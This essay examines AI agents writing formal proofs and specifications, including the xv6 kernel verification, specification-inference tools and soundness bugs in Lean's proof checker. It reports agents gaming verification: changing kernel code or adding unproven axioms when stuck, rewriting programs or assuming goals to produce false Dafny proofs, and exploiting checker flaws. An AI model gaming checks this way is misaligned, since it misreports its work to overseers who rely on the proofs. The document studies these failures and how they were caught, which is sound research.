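The proof starts with a model of the hardware, built on the formal description of the processor adopted by RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard. That description breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as translating a memory address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial port that carries the console, and power failures. The proof must hold even if another core, a device or a power cut intervenes between any two of those steps.

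The theorem concerns the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and of the initial disk, so nobody has to trust the compiler. To reason about several cores at once, the proof uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks which part of the system owns each piece of memory. Suppose two cores both add 1 to a shared counter. Each loads the value, adds 1 and stores the result, so if both load 5, both store 6 and one addition disappears. A lock prevents this, and the proof gives the lock an invariant:

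(lock = 0 and the lock owns the counter) or (lock = 1 and one core owns the counter).

To take the lock, a core writes 1 to it and reads the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, that core now owns the counter. No other core can touch the counter until the owner gives it back, so the rest of the proof can treat the addition as if the machine had only one core.

A kernel never finishes, so the proof can't describe its final result. Let S(p) mean that the machine can safely keep running from point p. For a function that returns to its caller, the agents prove, roughly, that

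S(the point where it returns) implies S(the point where it starts).

They join these results all the way back to the first instruction after power-on. The kernel therefore keeps its internal data consistent whatever programs run on it, including hostile ones.

The final theorem extends this to several ordinary programs and describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the only possible response is "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. This requires the kernel to start the shell, find the right program on disk, run it and pass its output to the serial port correctly. The theorem also covers other commands, including ones that write files or pass one program's output to another, and it holds across any number of power failures. If the user overwrites the shell, the kernel stays intact but the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the console.

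The theorem doesn't guarantee progress. A machine that hung forever without printing anything would still satisfy it, since it would never print a wrong answer. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks of secret data from one process to another. The RISC-V standard lets processors reorder memory operations more freely than the model does, so the theorem doesn't apply to every chip that meets the standard.

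### The effort compared with seL4

The project took 102 days from the initial idea, including work on the framework, so a fair comparison should use the seL4 figure that includes reusable tools. The paper doesn't give the two researchers' working hours, so the table shows an estimate, assuming that both worked full time on all 102 days and that a person-year has 220 working days.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
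|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in the kernel | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort | 20.5 person-years | 204 person-days |
| Person-days per line of code | 0.52 | 0.03 |

On these assumptions, xv6 took about one-seventeenth as much human effort per line as seL4. The theorems differ, though. The seL4 proof shows that the code, running on one core, does everything a full specification requires. The xv6 proof covers several cores, devices and a file system, and the 102 days include verifying the user programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on an existing processor model and on decades of research that the seL4 team didn't have.

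The proof is ten times longer per line of code, but its length is weak evidence of its cost. Tools generated about 330,000 of the lines, and only about 725,000 concern the kernel itself, or 109 per line of code. The agents also spelled out steps that a human author would leave to Rocq's automation, because this made the proofs faster to check. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent port everything to Lean, the result was about half as long.

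Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus an unstated amount for several cloud machines. Subscriptions charge a flat fee, so a company that paid by the token would have spent much more. The agents wrote 235 million tokens, read about 2.5 billion new ones and reread 171.8 billion. At Opus 5.5's prices, assuming the agents stored all the new input, that comes to

20 × 235 + 5 × 2,500 + 0.2 × 171,800 ≈ $52,000.

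This figure is rough because the project used several models and about 9% of the session records are missing. It works out to about four cents per line of proof the agents wrote. The earlier estimate for OSS-Verify implied just under three cents per line. The two agree fairly well, although the xv6 agents reread far more text for each token they wrote.

At the 2014 rate of about $140,000 per person-year, 204 person-days of human work would cost about $130,000, two and a half times as much as the tokens. The work and tokens together cost about $27 per line of code, compared with about $330 for seL4's verification and tools. Most of the remaining cost is therefore expert time, and cheaper tokens would not reduce it unless better models also needed less supervision.

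### What the experts still did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. The median prompt was 13 words long, and many were just instructions for an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. In the longer ones, the researchers usually settled a design question, such as which abstraction to use. The prompts total about 160,000 words, which would take 67 hours to type at 40 words a minute. So if the researchers worked close to full time, they spent most of that time reading and thinking.

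The researchers found agents "not at all good" at introducing abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described every function by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. The agents could finish them once the researchers made them describe files, directories and a directory tree instead.

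People also had to help with concurrency by deciding which invariants to use and which function owned each piece of shared data at each moment. Once they had decided, the agents did the proofs well.

Without a good design, an agent could work for days without making progress. When asked to prove that the kernel could safely run any user program, one agent started stating theorems about every instruction the program might execute and everything its memory might contain. The researchers stopped such agents, discarded their work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame this on their own incomplete understanding of the problems, and found that watching an agent fail helped them see what to ask for.

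Other agents could sometimes take over this supervision. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design for part of the file system. The researchers then asked two more agents to review it. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the original agent finished the proof in about two hours.

Agents also tried to get past proofs they were stuck on by changing the problem. To create a file, xv6 reserves an unused record on the disk and then opens it. An agent had to prove that no other process could change the record between those two steps, but it couldn't. In one attempt it altered the kernel's source code, and in another it added the missing claim as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught the altered code because the agent had no permission to change the official version, and an automatic report listed the new axiom. The proof had failed because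 of a bug elsewhere in the kernel, which marked a deleted file's record as free too early.

That was one of 13 bugs the project found. Ten were in the kernel, and one was in the search program grep, which silently stopped reading when it reached a very long line. The other two were in the processor model and in the tool that translates it into Lean. The researchers noticed one of the kernel bugs when they specified what the command to stop a process should do. Asking the kernel to stop process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot so that some future process would be stopped as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants, so it didn't make the proof fail.

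### Which specifications people had to read

The agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions. The researchers didn't need to audit most of these carefully because, as in the Fermat run, the rest of the proof tests the intermediate statements. If function F calls function G, the proof about F relies on G's specification, so it fails if that specification guarantees too little or requires something F can't provide.

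For example, agents had separately verified the code that prints the kernel's own messages and the code that prints users' output. Each proof assumed that its code had sole control of the serial port, so the proofs couldn't be combined. The conflict revealed a real bug in which both pieces of code could write to the port at once and overflow its buffer.

No later proof tests the final theorem in this way, so someone has to read its statement and every definition it depends on. For the console theorem, that is 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of processor model that other projects can share. The 4,627 lines are less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote but about 70% as long as the kernel's source code, so reading the specification instead of the code saved much less reading than the size of the proof suggests. About two-thirds of the 4,627 lines describe the machine and its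 devices, and someone verifying another kernel on the same hardware could reuse them.

Testing can reveal mistakes in a hardware model that reading misses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious, their model disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. Rocq had already accepted proofs based on the wrong model, and they had to correct the model, the disk driver's invariant and the proofs that depended on it.

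The worst mistake was in the crash-safety theorem, which was supposed to show that the file system survives a power failure. The theorem was true but useless. It assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a crash could never damage anything the kernel would later read.

The researchers learned of this by accident when, near the end of the work on the kernel, they asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were complete and to archive their notes. The agent answered that crash safety was unfinished. It had already described the theorem as vacuous in its notes, but in one bullet point among many low-level details, and nobody had read the notes in full. The proof now uses the disk as it was at the moment of the crash. A team with less experience than Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who have published work on verified crash-safe file systems since 2015, could easily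 have released the vacuous theorem.

### Changing the code and changing the specification

A small edit to the source code can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs across the project. Human specialists would be unlikely to repair so many proofs after every edit, but agents did so 26 times. In the 25 cases with full records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. These 25 repairs took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' total time. On seL4, by comparison, even a small local optimisation took two or three days to verify.

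The longest repair took 12.2 hours. The code had gained a new check, so its specification had to change as well as its addresses. Adapting to a corrected version of the processor model took 10.9 hours, partly because it required changes to the proofs about memory translation.

Changing specifications was the slowest part of the project, because one change could affect many other files. To prove the theorem about "echo hello world", the researchers repeatedly found that a kernel service's specification guaranteed too little, strengthened it, and tried again. Each round took about an hour and usually exposed only one problem. Agents also wrote new specifications and proofs more easily than they revised old ones, and even simple reorganisations needed careful supervision.

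Kleppmann's comparison with handwritten proofs matters less here, because the agents wrote the proofs and revising specifications became the bottleneck. The people involved already knew how the system should behave, since Unix systems have behaved much the same way for decades. A firm whose requirements change every month would have to revise its specifications more often. A firm that mostly fixes bugs or speeds up existing code would benefit more from cheap proof repairs.

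### Could less expert users repeat it?

Kaashoek is one of the creators of xv6, and both researchers had verified concurrent, crash-safe storage systems before. Few firms employ anyone with that background. The agents were weak at abstraction and concurrency, the areas where the researchers had the most experience, so the 17-fold saving may be larger than most teams could expect.

Another expert's project supports the same conclusion. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou guided Claude to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She wrote none of the proof code, but the agent had as a template the proof of a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months.

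Fluency in a particular proof language seems to matter less now. When one of the MIT researchers switched the project from Rocq to Lean, the other barely noticed apart from the faster checking, because they discussed the proof with the agents at a level far above the syntax. An engineer who understands a kernel thoroughly but has never written a proof script might therefore get further than before. The engineer would still need to recognise a bad invariant or an empty theorem, and the reviewing agents could only partly substitute for that knowledge.

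A second team could also build on Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work. About 265,000 lines of their proof concern RISC-V machines in general, and the project's public files include the agents' notes on designs that failed. A good test would be whether kernel engineers with no background in verification could use this material to verify a different system. Success at a similar cost would be much stronger evidence that ordinary firms could do the same.

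## Whether AI can also write the specification

Most firms have no formal specification, but they have tests, code, documentation and records of what their systems have done. AI agents can now draft a specification from any of these, often within hours. The drafts tend to repeat the errors and omissions in their source material.

### Reusing a test

OSS-Verify avoided writing specifications by turning existing fuzz harnesses into theorems. Lim and colleagues give an example of how little such a theorem may cover. In it, a small library lets programs read a stream of bytes. One function opens the stream and returns a handle that identifies the stream in later calls, another reads from the stream, and a third closes the handle.

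The handle stores the stream's total length, cap, and the number of bytes already read, pos. When a program asks for len bytes, the library should supply no more than the cap − pos bytes that remain. By mistake, it compares the request with cap instead. It then copies bytes starting at pos, so a request that is no larger than cap can still overrun the end of the stream by

pos + len − cap bytes.

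The library's fuzz harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes the handle. Because pos is 0 when it makes that request, cap equals cap − pos, and confusing the two has no effect. An agent can therefore prove that the harness never crashes on any input.

Suppose a program reads a 64-byte stream in two chunks of 40 bytes. This is legal, since programs normally read streams piece by piece.

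| | pos before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied | pos after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 | 0 to 39 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 to 79 | 80 |

The last byte of the stream is number 63, so the second read runs 40 + 40 − 64 = 16 bytes past the end. The theorem about the harness is still true, but it applies only to programs that read once.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with "verification harnesses" that can make any legal sequence of calls. Such a harness treats its input as a list of instructions, in which one byte selects open, read or close and the next supplies a number, such as the length of a read. A theorem about all inputs therefore covers all these sequences. Agents extract the rules of legal use from the library's code and documentation, and the harness skips any instruction that would break one. Without these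 rules, the theorem would be false even for a perfect library, because a program that reads from a closed handle may crash through its own fault. For the faulty library, the new theorem is false because one of the inputs encodes the two 40-byte reads, so trying to prove it would expose the bug.

This theorem is harder to prove even when the library is correct. With the fuzz harness, an agent can follow one fixed path of calls from a fresh start, but the new harness allows call sequences of any length, and each call begins in whatever state the earlier calls left. The agent has to find an invariant that holds after every legal call, which here includes pos ≤ cap, and prove that each function preserves it. The faulty read breaks this invariant because pos reaches 80. For a real library, the invariant would also have to describe allocated memory and which part of the program owns each buffer,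 and the agent would have to prove it about machine code. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

The team built harnesses for 29 of the OSS-Verify libraries. On average, the old fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones use 89.3%. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure rose from 6.5% to 100%. Running the new harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests has exposed new bugs. But the team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries that are among those people would most like to see verified, because each has more than 2,000 functions and its harness would be too large to review properly.

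The review matters because a verification harness can have gaps too. The published harness for the small library sets the length of each read to the remainder after dividing a byte by 64. The remainder is at most 63, so the harness never makes the legal 64-byte read that the original fuzz harness made. It also keeps only one handle open at a time, although the paper counts several open handles among the legal uses. Both gaps are easy to fix once noticed, but a proof would succeed without revealing them.

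### Inferring it from the code

An agent can also read a program and describe what each part does. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to plan which functions and loops in a C program need specifications, and another to write them. Frama-C, an automatic verifier for C, then checks them against the code. When a function fails its check, a repair agent looks for the cause, which may be a vague specification of another function it calls. A fourth agent looks for specifications that are true but too weak.

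The team tested SpecAgent on 50 programs that already had trusted specifications. The programs came from 14 open-source projects and averaged 456 lines. About 97% of the specifications SpecAgent wrote were correct, and they covered 89% of the trusted ones. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex was almost as accurate but covered only 82%.

"Correct" here means that the program does what the specification requires. If the program has a bug, a specification that accurately describes the bug counts as correct. This does little harm when someone else has chosen the final property and the inferred specifications are only steps towards proving it. In a second test, the team supplied 811 properties, such as the absence of certain crashes, and SpecAgent's specifications enabled Frama-C to prove 604 of them. A wrong or weak intermediate step would usually have blocked the proof, as it would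 have in the xv6 project.

A specification inferred from code is much less useful as the final property to prove. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16 characters. The list omits "n", so the function wrongly rejects nullptr, a keyword in recent versions of C. When the researchers asked Claude Code to specify the function from its code, the resulting specification required the function to reject every word whose first letter is not on the list, so the faulty code met the specification.

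FM-Agent, their alternative, starts at the program's entry point and works out what each function should do from how other functions use it and from background material such as the C standard. For the keyword function, it produced a specification that covers all the standard keywords, so rejecting nullptr counts as a bug. The researchers applied FM-Agent to four systems written by coding agents, totaling 277,000 lines of code. In about two days it found 522 new bugs, including 339 in the compiler. A simpler version that specified each function from its own code found only 57 in the compiler. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the better specifications, because the simpler version also skipped FM-Agent's step-by-step reasoning about the code.

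FM-Agent writes its specifications in plain language, and a language model judges whether the code meets them. FM-Agent confirms each bug by running a test, but it proves nothing about the functions where it finds no bug. It also helps least with functions at the top of the program, which have no callers from which to infer their purpose.

### Translating documents and requirements

Documents describe what people wanted, so a specification based on them should be less likely to repeat the code's bugs. But documents leave a lot out. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a survey of earlier tools by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, lists ambiguity first among the obstacles. One tool converted 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch into formal specifications. Tools generally did better at writing single assertions than at specifying whole functions.

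*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested newer models on 206 short Python programs, half of them correct and half buggy. Each came with an English description and a formal assertion about its result. An agent running GPT-5.6 had to translate each program, the library functions it used, and any conditions on its inputs into Dafny, then prove or refute the assertion.

An agent with no restrictions "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the code, in 35% it had restated the goal using library functions it invented, and in the rest it had assumed something it should have proved. Lahiri prevented most of the false proofs by dividing the work into stages. The agent had to define the library functions and input conditions before it received the assertion, and it couldn't change them later. Under these rules it proved 72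 of the 103 correct programs and only 5 of the buggy ones. When it also looked for counterexamples, it reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts were right.

Most of the mistakes came from conditions missing from the descriptions. One description specified 2ⁿ modulo p without requiring p to be positive, and the agent found a counterexample with p = −1. Another program, for converting decimal numbers to binary, gave the wrong result for −3. Lahiri counted these as the agent's errors because the programs were supposed to be correct. But the counterexamples were real, and only the person who wanted the program could say whether they mattered. In other cases the agent assumed too much. For example, it assumed that two lists contained only whole numbers, and so "proved" two buggy programs that failed only on fractions.

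A bug in the code can still end up in the specification, as one false proof shows. A buggy program returned one more than the maximum of a list, and the assertion required the result to equal Python's built-in maximum. The agent had to define that built-in function in Dafny. It copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, so the definition had the same bug and the proof succeeded.

The typical program in this experiment was seven lines long, and the agent was given the main assertion. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent fills in the conditions around a property someone else has chosen.

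Mathematics gives better evidence about translating the property itself. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent based on GPT-5.2 could translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well-formed, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of these, or 27%, differed in meaning from the original.

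One of the textbook statements is that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The author assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Lean's mathematics library, by convention, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

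Lean's error messages helped the agent write more well-formed statements, but often ones with the wrong meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and two AI judges accepted 45 as faithful. With access to the error messages, it produced 203, but the judges accepted only 127.

With the latest models, changes of meaning have gone from common to fairly rare, at least for statements whose meaning is already settled. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt per statement and no tools, and about 95% of their translations were well-formed. An AI judge rejected 54 of these, but a closer review, also by AI, found that only 4 of the 54 had changed the meaning. The true number of errors is probably somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and about 4% of the older agent's accepted translations were wrong. The models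 may also have seen the textbooks in training.

Even in mathematics, a statement's meaning often depends on the text around it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 460 statements that supplies this context and, where necessary, fixes one interpretation. A payroll department would have to do the same for "week", whose meaning may depend on a union contract that the handbook doesn't mention.

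### Learning from the running system

A trace, which is a record of what a system actually did, can correct a misreading of its code. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents read a system's code, documents and bug reports, then write a model of how the system moves from one state to the next and a list of properties it should always have. The agents add logging to the real system, run it, and check that the model can reproduce every trace. A model checker then searches the model for states that violate a property. Unlike a proof, this search usually covers only a limited range of cases. Finally, the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real code.

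The same researchers used to spend months writing models like these. Specula took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours per system, including the search for bugs. Across 48 systems it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team has reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 so far.

Traces show only what a system can do, so an agent can match them with a model that also permits things the system must never do. This happened with Kudu, a data storage system that keeps copies of a log on several machines. An agent made the model fit a trace by letting a machine overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, which also let a delayed message erase committed entries. Specula caught the mistake because it also checked that no two machines ever disagree about committed entries, a property taken from the protocol's published design rather than from the traces.

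Published designs can mislead an agent too. Under the standard rules, an entry counts as committed only when most machines have saved it to disk. The database MongoDB can be set to treat an entry as committed as soon as most machines hold it in memory, which is faster but less safe. An agent that applied the standard rule would report this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker property to match.

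*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) reports a test in which seven models wrote specifications of the payment software at Dubray's own restaurant, working from its source code. Dubray tested each specification on 101 recorded steps, giving it the state of a payment and an action and requiring it to predict the next state exactly. Any faults in the software would also appear in the recorded steps. In the simplest format, the four Claude models averaged between 95.8% and 100%. The weakest of the four scored zero in a more elaborate format because it copied a programming convention from the source code and its specifications never ran.

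But some of the recorded behaviour was wrong. In two scenarios the software charged $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked it as paid. A specification could score 100% on these recordings only by reproducing the errors. When Dubray repeated the recordings with a corrected version of the software, a specification that had scored 100% on the old ones failed on exactly the six steps that the correction had changed.

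The recordings also came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. If the restaurant's software sends the same payment request twice, the real service refuses the second one and returns the original payment's number inside a web link. The software and the emulator both expected the number in a separate field, so part of the code for recovering from errors could never run in practice. Comparing the software with the emulator couldn't reveal this mistake, because the same author and AI models had produced both, but a single request to the payment company's own test service revealed it.

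### Checking a draft

One way to test a draft specification is to check that it accepts programs known to be right and rejects programs known to be wrong. The first attempt at specifying "sorted" fails this test because it accepts the routine that returns an empty list. A firm's bug history is a good source of test programs, because each fix leaves a faulty version and a corrected one. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues wrote specifications by hand for six bugs in open-source projects. Their specifications distinguished the faulty versions from the corrected ones, which the projects' own tests had failed to do.

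This method detects an omission only if the omission lets one of the bad programs satisfy the specification. The labels can also be wrong. One program labeled buggy in Lahiri's experiment failed only on negative numbers, which its description had excluded.

SpecAgent can look for omissions without any bad programs. It uses the verifier to try to prove, from the specification alone, that calling a function twice with the same input gives the same result. A specification that requires only an ordered output would fail, because for the input 3, 1, 2 it permits both 1, 2, 3 and an empty list. But the faulty specification of the keyword function would pass, because it permits only one result for each input. The check can also raise a false alarm when users would accept any of several answers, such as a list with two customers called Smith in either order.

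Benchmarks can apply a stricter test because they already have a trusted specification. CLEVER, for example, requires a model's specification to be equivalent to the benchmark's own, according to Amrollahi and colleagues. In their own trials, they gave models the ready-made specifications from Verina, a set of 189 tasks, so their results cover only programming and proof. Neither test would help a firm that has no specification to compare with.

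A draft specification can also be impossible to satisfy. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a theorem that rests on them is vacuous. An agent can test for this by trying to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions alone. Failing to prove it doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, but finding one concrete example that meets all of them does. An agent can check in a similar way whether any program could meet the requirements. One assertion in Lahiri's experiment required the result to be as long as each of two inputs, which no program can achieve when the inputs differ in length.

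Neither check detects assumptions that are possible but unrealistic. The useless crash-safety theorem about xv6 would have passed both, because assuming a fresh disk at every reboot is not contradictory.

Translating a draft specification back into plain language lets people who can't read Lean or Dafny compare it with what they asked for. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes an automatic version of this check. A model translates a rule into formal language, back into English and into formal language again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On a separate measure, the meaning of rules that failed this test changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as the meaning of rules that passed. Failure is therefore a useful warning, but a misread rule can still pass because the later translations may preserve the mistake.

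Some errors are easy to miss even in plain language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful version requires a single point x in the set where the function is at its largest:

there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x).

A second version reverses the order:

for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

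The reversed version is trivially true, because x can be y itself. An accurate back-translation would keep the reversed order, and a hurried reader might not notice. The third version omits the requirement that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. Trying to prove it would expose that mistake, but a proof of the reversed version would succeed at once.

Several models can also write drafts independently, and a tool can then try to prove the drafts equivalent. Where two drafts differ in meaning, the difference often raises a question for the user, such as which duplicates to remove from a list. But it can be hard to tell whether they differ. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted and proved 113 pairs equivalent, but their tools couldn't settle the other 70.

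Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In the same study, a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Comparing specifications drafted from different material is probably a better check than comparing drafts by different models. In FM-Agent, a specification based on a function's callers revealed a bug that a specification based on the function's own code had hidden.

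The table applies these checks to three possible mistakes in a specification of the payroll company's overtime rule, which pays one and a half times the normal rate for hours over 40 a week.

| Mistake in the draft | Known good and bad programs | Search for contradictions | Automatic round trip | Independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires only that overtime pays more than the normal rate | Reveal it if a bad program pays double | Misses it | Probably misses it | Probably reveal it |
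| Applies only to weeks with both more and fewer than 40 hours | Reveal it, because every bad program passes | Reveals it | Probably misses it | Probably reveal it |
| Counts a Sunday night shift in the wrong week | Reveal it only if someone has settled the right answer | Misses it | Misses it | Reveal it only if the drafts disagree |

### Who decides what is wanted

Stating a known requirement in formal language, modelling an existing program and writing the intermediate specifications for a proof are all becoming cheap. The Sunday night shift is harder to specify because there may be no right answer until someone chooses one.

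In a similar case at Dubray's restaurant, an early version of the AI-written correction automatically refunded the partial charge when a customer's card covered only part of a bill. The owner rejected this because the software can't tell which employees may issue refunds, so everyone on the staff would have been able to issue them. The rule against automatic refunds could not have been found through formal analysis because it depended on how the owner wanted to run the restaurant.

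AI can still make such decisions cheaper by finding the questions that need answers. It could turn each counterexample that Lahiri counted as a mistake into a short question for the program's owner, such as "Must p be positive?" Suppose an agent drafts the payroll specification and finds 200 questions, and a manager needs 15 minutes to settle each one. That takes 50 hours, or about $4,000 at the rate used earlier for seL4, and the manager doesn't need to know a formal language. A firm with clear, stable rules would have fewer questions to answer, while one that had never agreed on its rules would pay much more.

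The manager can only answer questions that the agent finds. Nobody at the restaurant would have been asked about the payment number, because the software and the emulator gave the same wrong answer.

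## What checking, trusting and maintaining the proofs still costs

Once an agent finishes a proof, someone still has to find out what it covers, decide whether to trust the software that accepted it, and repair it when the code changes. One organisation can do some of this work for everyone who uses the same tools or hardware, so a firm gets that part almost free. Each project has to do the rest itself, and some of it, such as repairing proofs, recurs with every change to the code.

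### Auditing what was proved

The Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, is one of de Moura's main examples of verified software and has been tested unusually thoroughly. Ten agents wrote the library and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend-long attempt to break it with a Claude agent. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up once it knew the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files that imitate known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two other faults, either of which could be triggered by a forged 156-byte archive.

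One bug was a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This parser reads a file's size from the archive and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A forged archive can claim a size of several billion gigabytes, which crashes the program. The agents had proved nothing about the parser, and it wasn't in the trusted base of the compression theorem because that theorem doesn't depend on it. But a user who heard that lean-zip was verified could easily assume that the proofs covered the parser.

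The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program asks for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If n is the largest number a 64-bit processor can hold, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may write far more. This bug did lie in the trusted base, the unverified code underneath the program, and it affected every version of Lean. Lean's developers can fix it once for everyone, but only the lean-zip project can verify its own parser.

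The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than the number of runs suggests, because Lean's language rules already prevent most memory errors, even in programs with no proofs. An unverified Lean program might have done almost as well. The fuzzers used about 300 hours of computing, or $15 at an assumed five cents per core-hour, so most projects could afford to test the code around their proofs.

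An auditor also has to confirm that the proof checker checked every proof. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a library whose documentation listed part of its code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, as fully verified. The build file set the proof tool to assume that part's proof instead of checking it, and a mismatch between the code and the specification had gone unnoticed since August 2024. This is one side's account of a dispute with the library's developers. An agent could find a skipped proof like this in minutes, but only if it is asked to check for one.

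Projects can build some of the audit into the proof. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) pairs each theorem about a graphics program with a second theorem showing that the first one's assumptions hold for at least one concrete run. This rules out the simplest kind of vacuous theorem, one whose assumptions can never hold.

A firm pays for an audit of the theorem once per project, and again when the theorem or its assumptions change. If an agent only rewrites the code and repairs the proof, the old audit still applies.

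### Trusting the proof checker

Auditors can leave the proof unread only if they trust the proof checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the proof checker that made it possible to prove any statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem and reported it on 28 July. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour later (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

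Several similar flaws came to light that summer. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. In August they fixed two more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had exploited using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also lists repairs to software that the proof checker depends on, including a fix for a memory fault in the runtime and a move to a newer arithmetic library because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

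A flaw outside the proof checker can have the same effect. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used an optional fast mode, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer without checking each step. The compiled version of one text function didn't match its mathematical definition, which produced a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that Lean's maintainers merged a fix for a related memory problem in about three hours and corrected the mismatch within five days. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen that it relied on compiled code.

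AI makes such flaws more likely to matter because an agent keeps trying until the proof checker accepts something. If a bug in the program makes the theorem false, only an attempt that exploits a flaw can succeed, whether or not the agent intends it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit of AI proofs written in an old version of Lean that had a known fault in its interface. The audit threw out 4 accepted solutions when the AI had 32 attempts at each problem, and 8 when it had 128. Stronger models can also search for flaws deliberately. De Moura responded to the Collatz episode by saying "This is going to keep happening", as Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

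A second proof checker, written independently, helps because a false proof must then get past two programs. If each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their flaws were unrelated, only one in a million would get past both. Real checkers are less independent than that. The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written separately in Rust, because of an unrelated flaw that nanoda's developers had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's flaw because its developers had copied that part of the design. In August, however, nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from OpenAI, while lean4lean was apparently immune to it. Running all three is therefore safer than choosing the best one. The xv6 proof has stronger protection because versions of it exist in both Rocq and Lean.

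Firms can free-ride on better proof checkers, as they can on shared open-source libraries. A non-profit, the Lean FRO, does much of the work for Lean. It plans to release commands by February 2027 that recheck a project with every proof checker supplied with Lean, and to support the development of new checkers. A firm then pays only to install updates and rerun its proofs. That could cost more where a regulator is involved. Brossard points out that a flaw like July's would undermine any Lean proofs submitted as evidence for aircraft software or Common Criteria certification until someone rechecked them with a corrected version.

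### Matching the model to the machine

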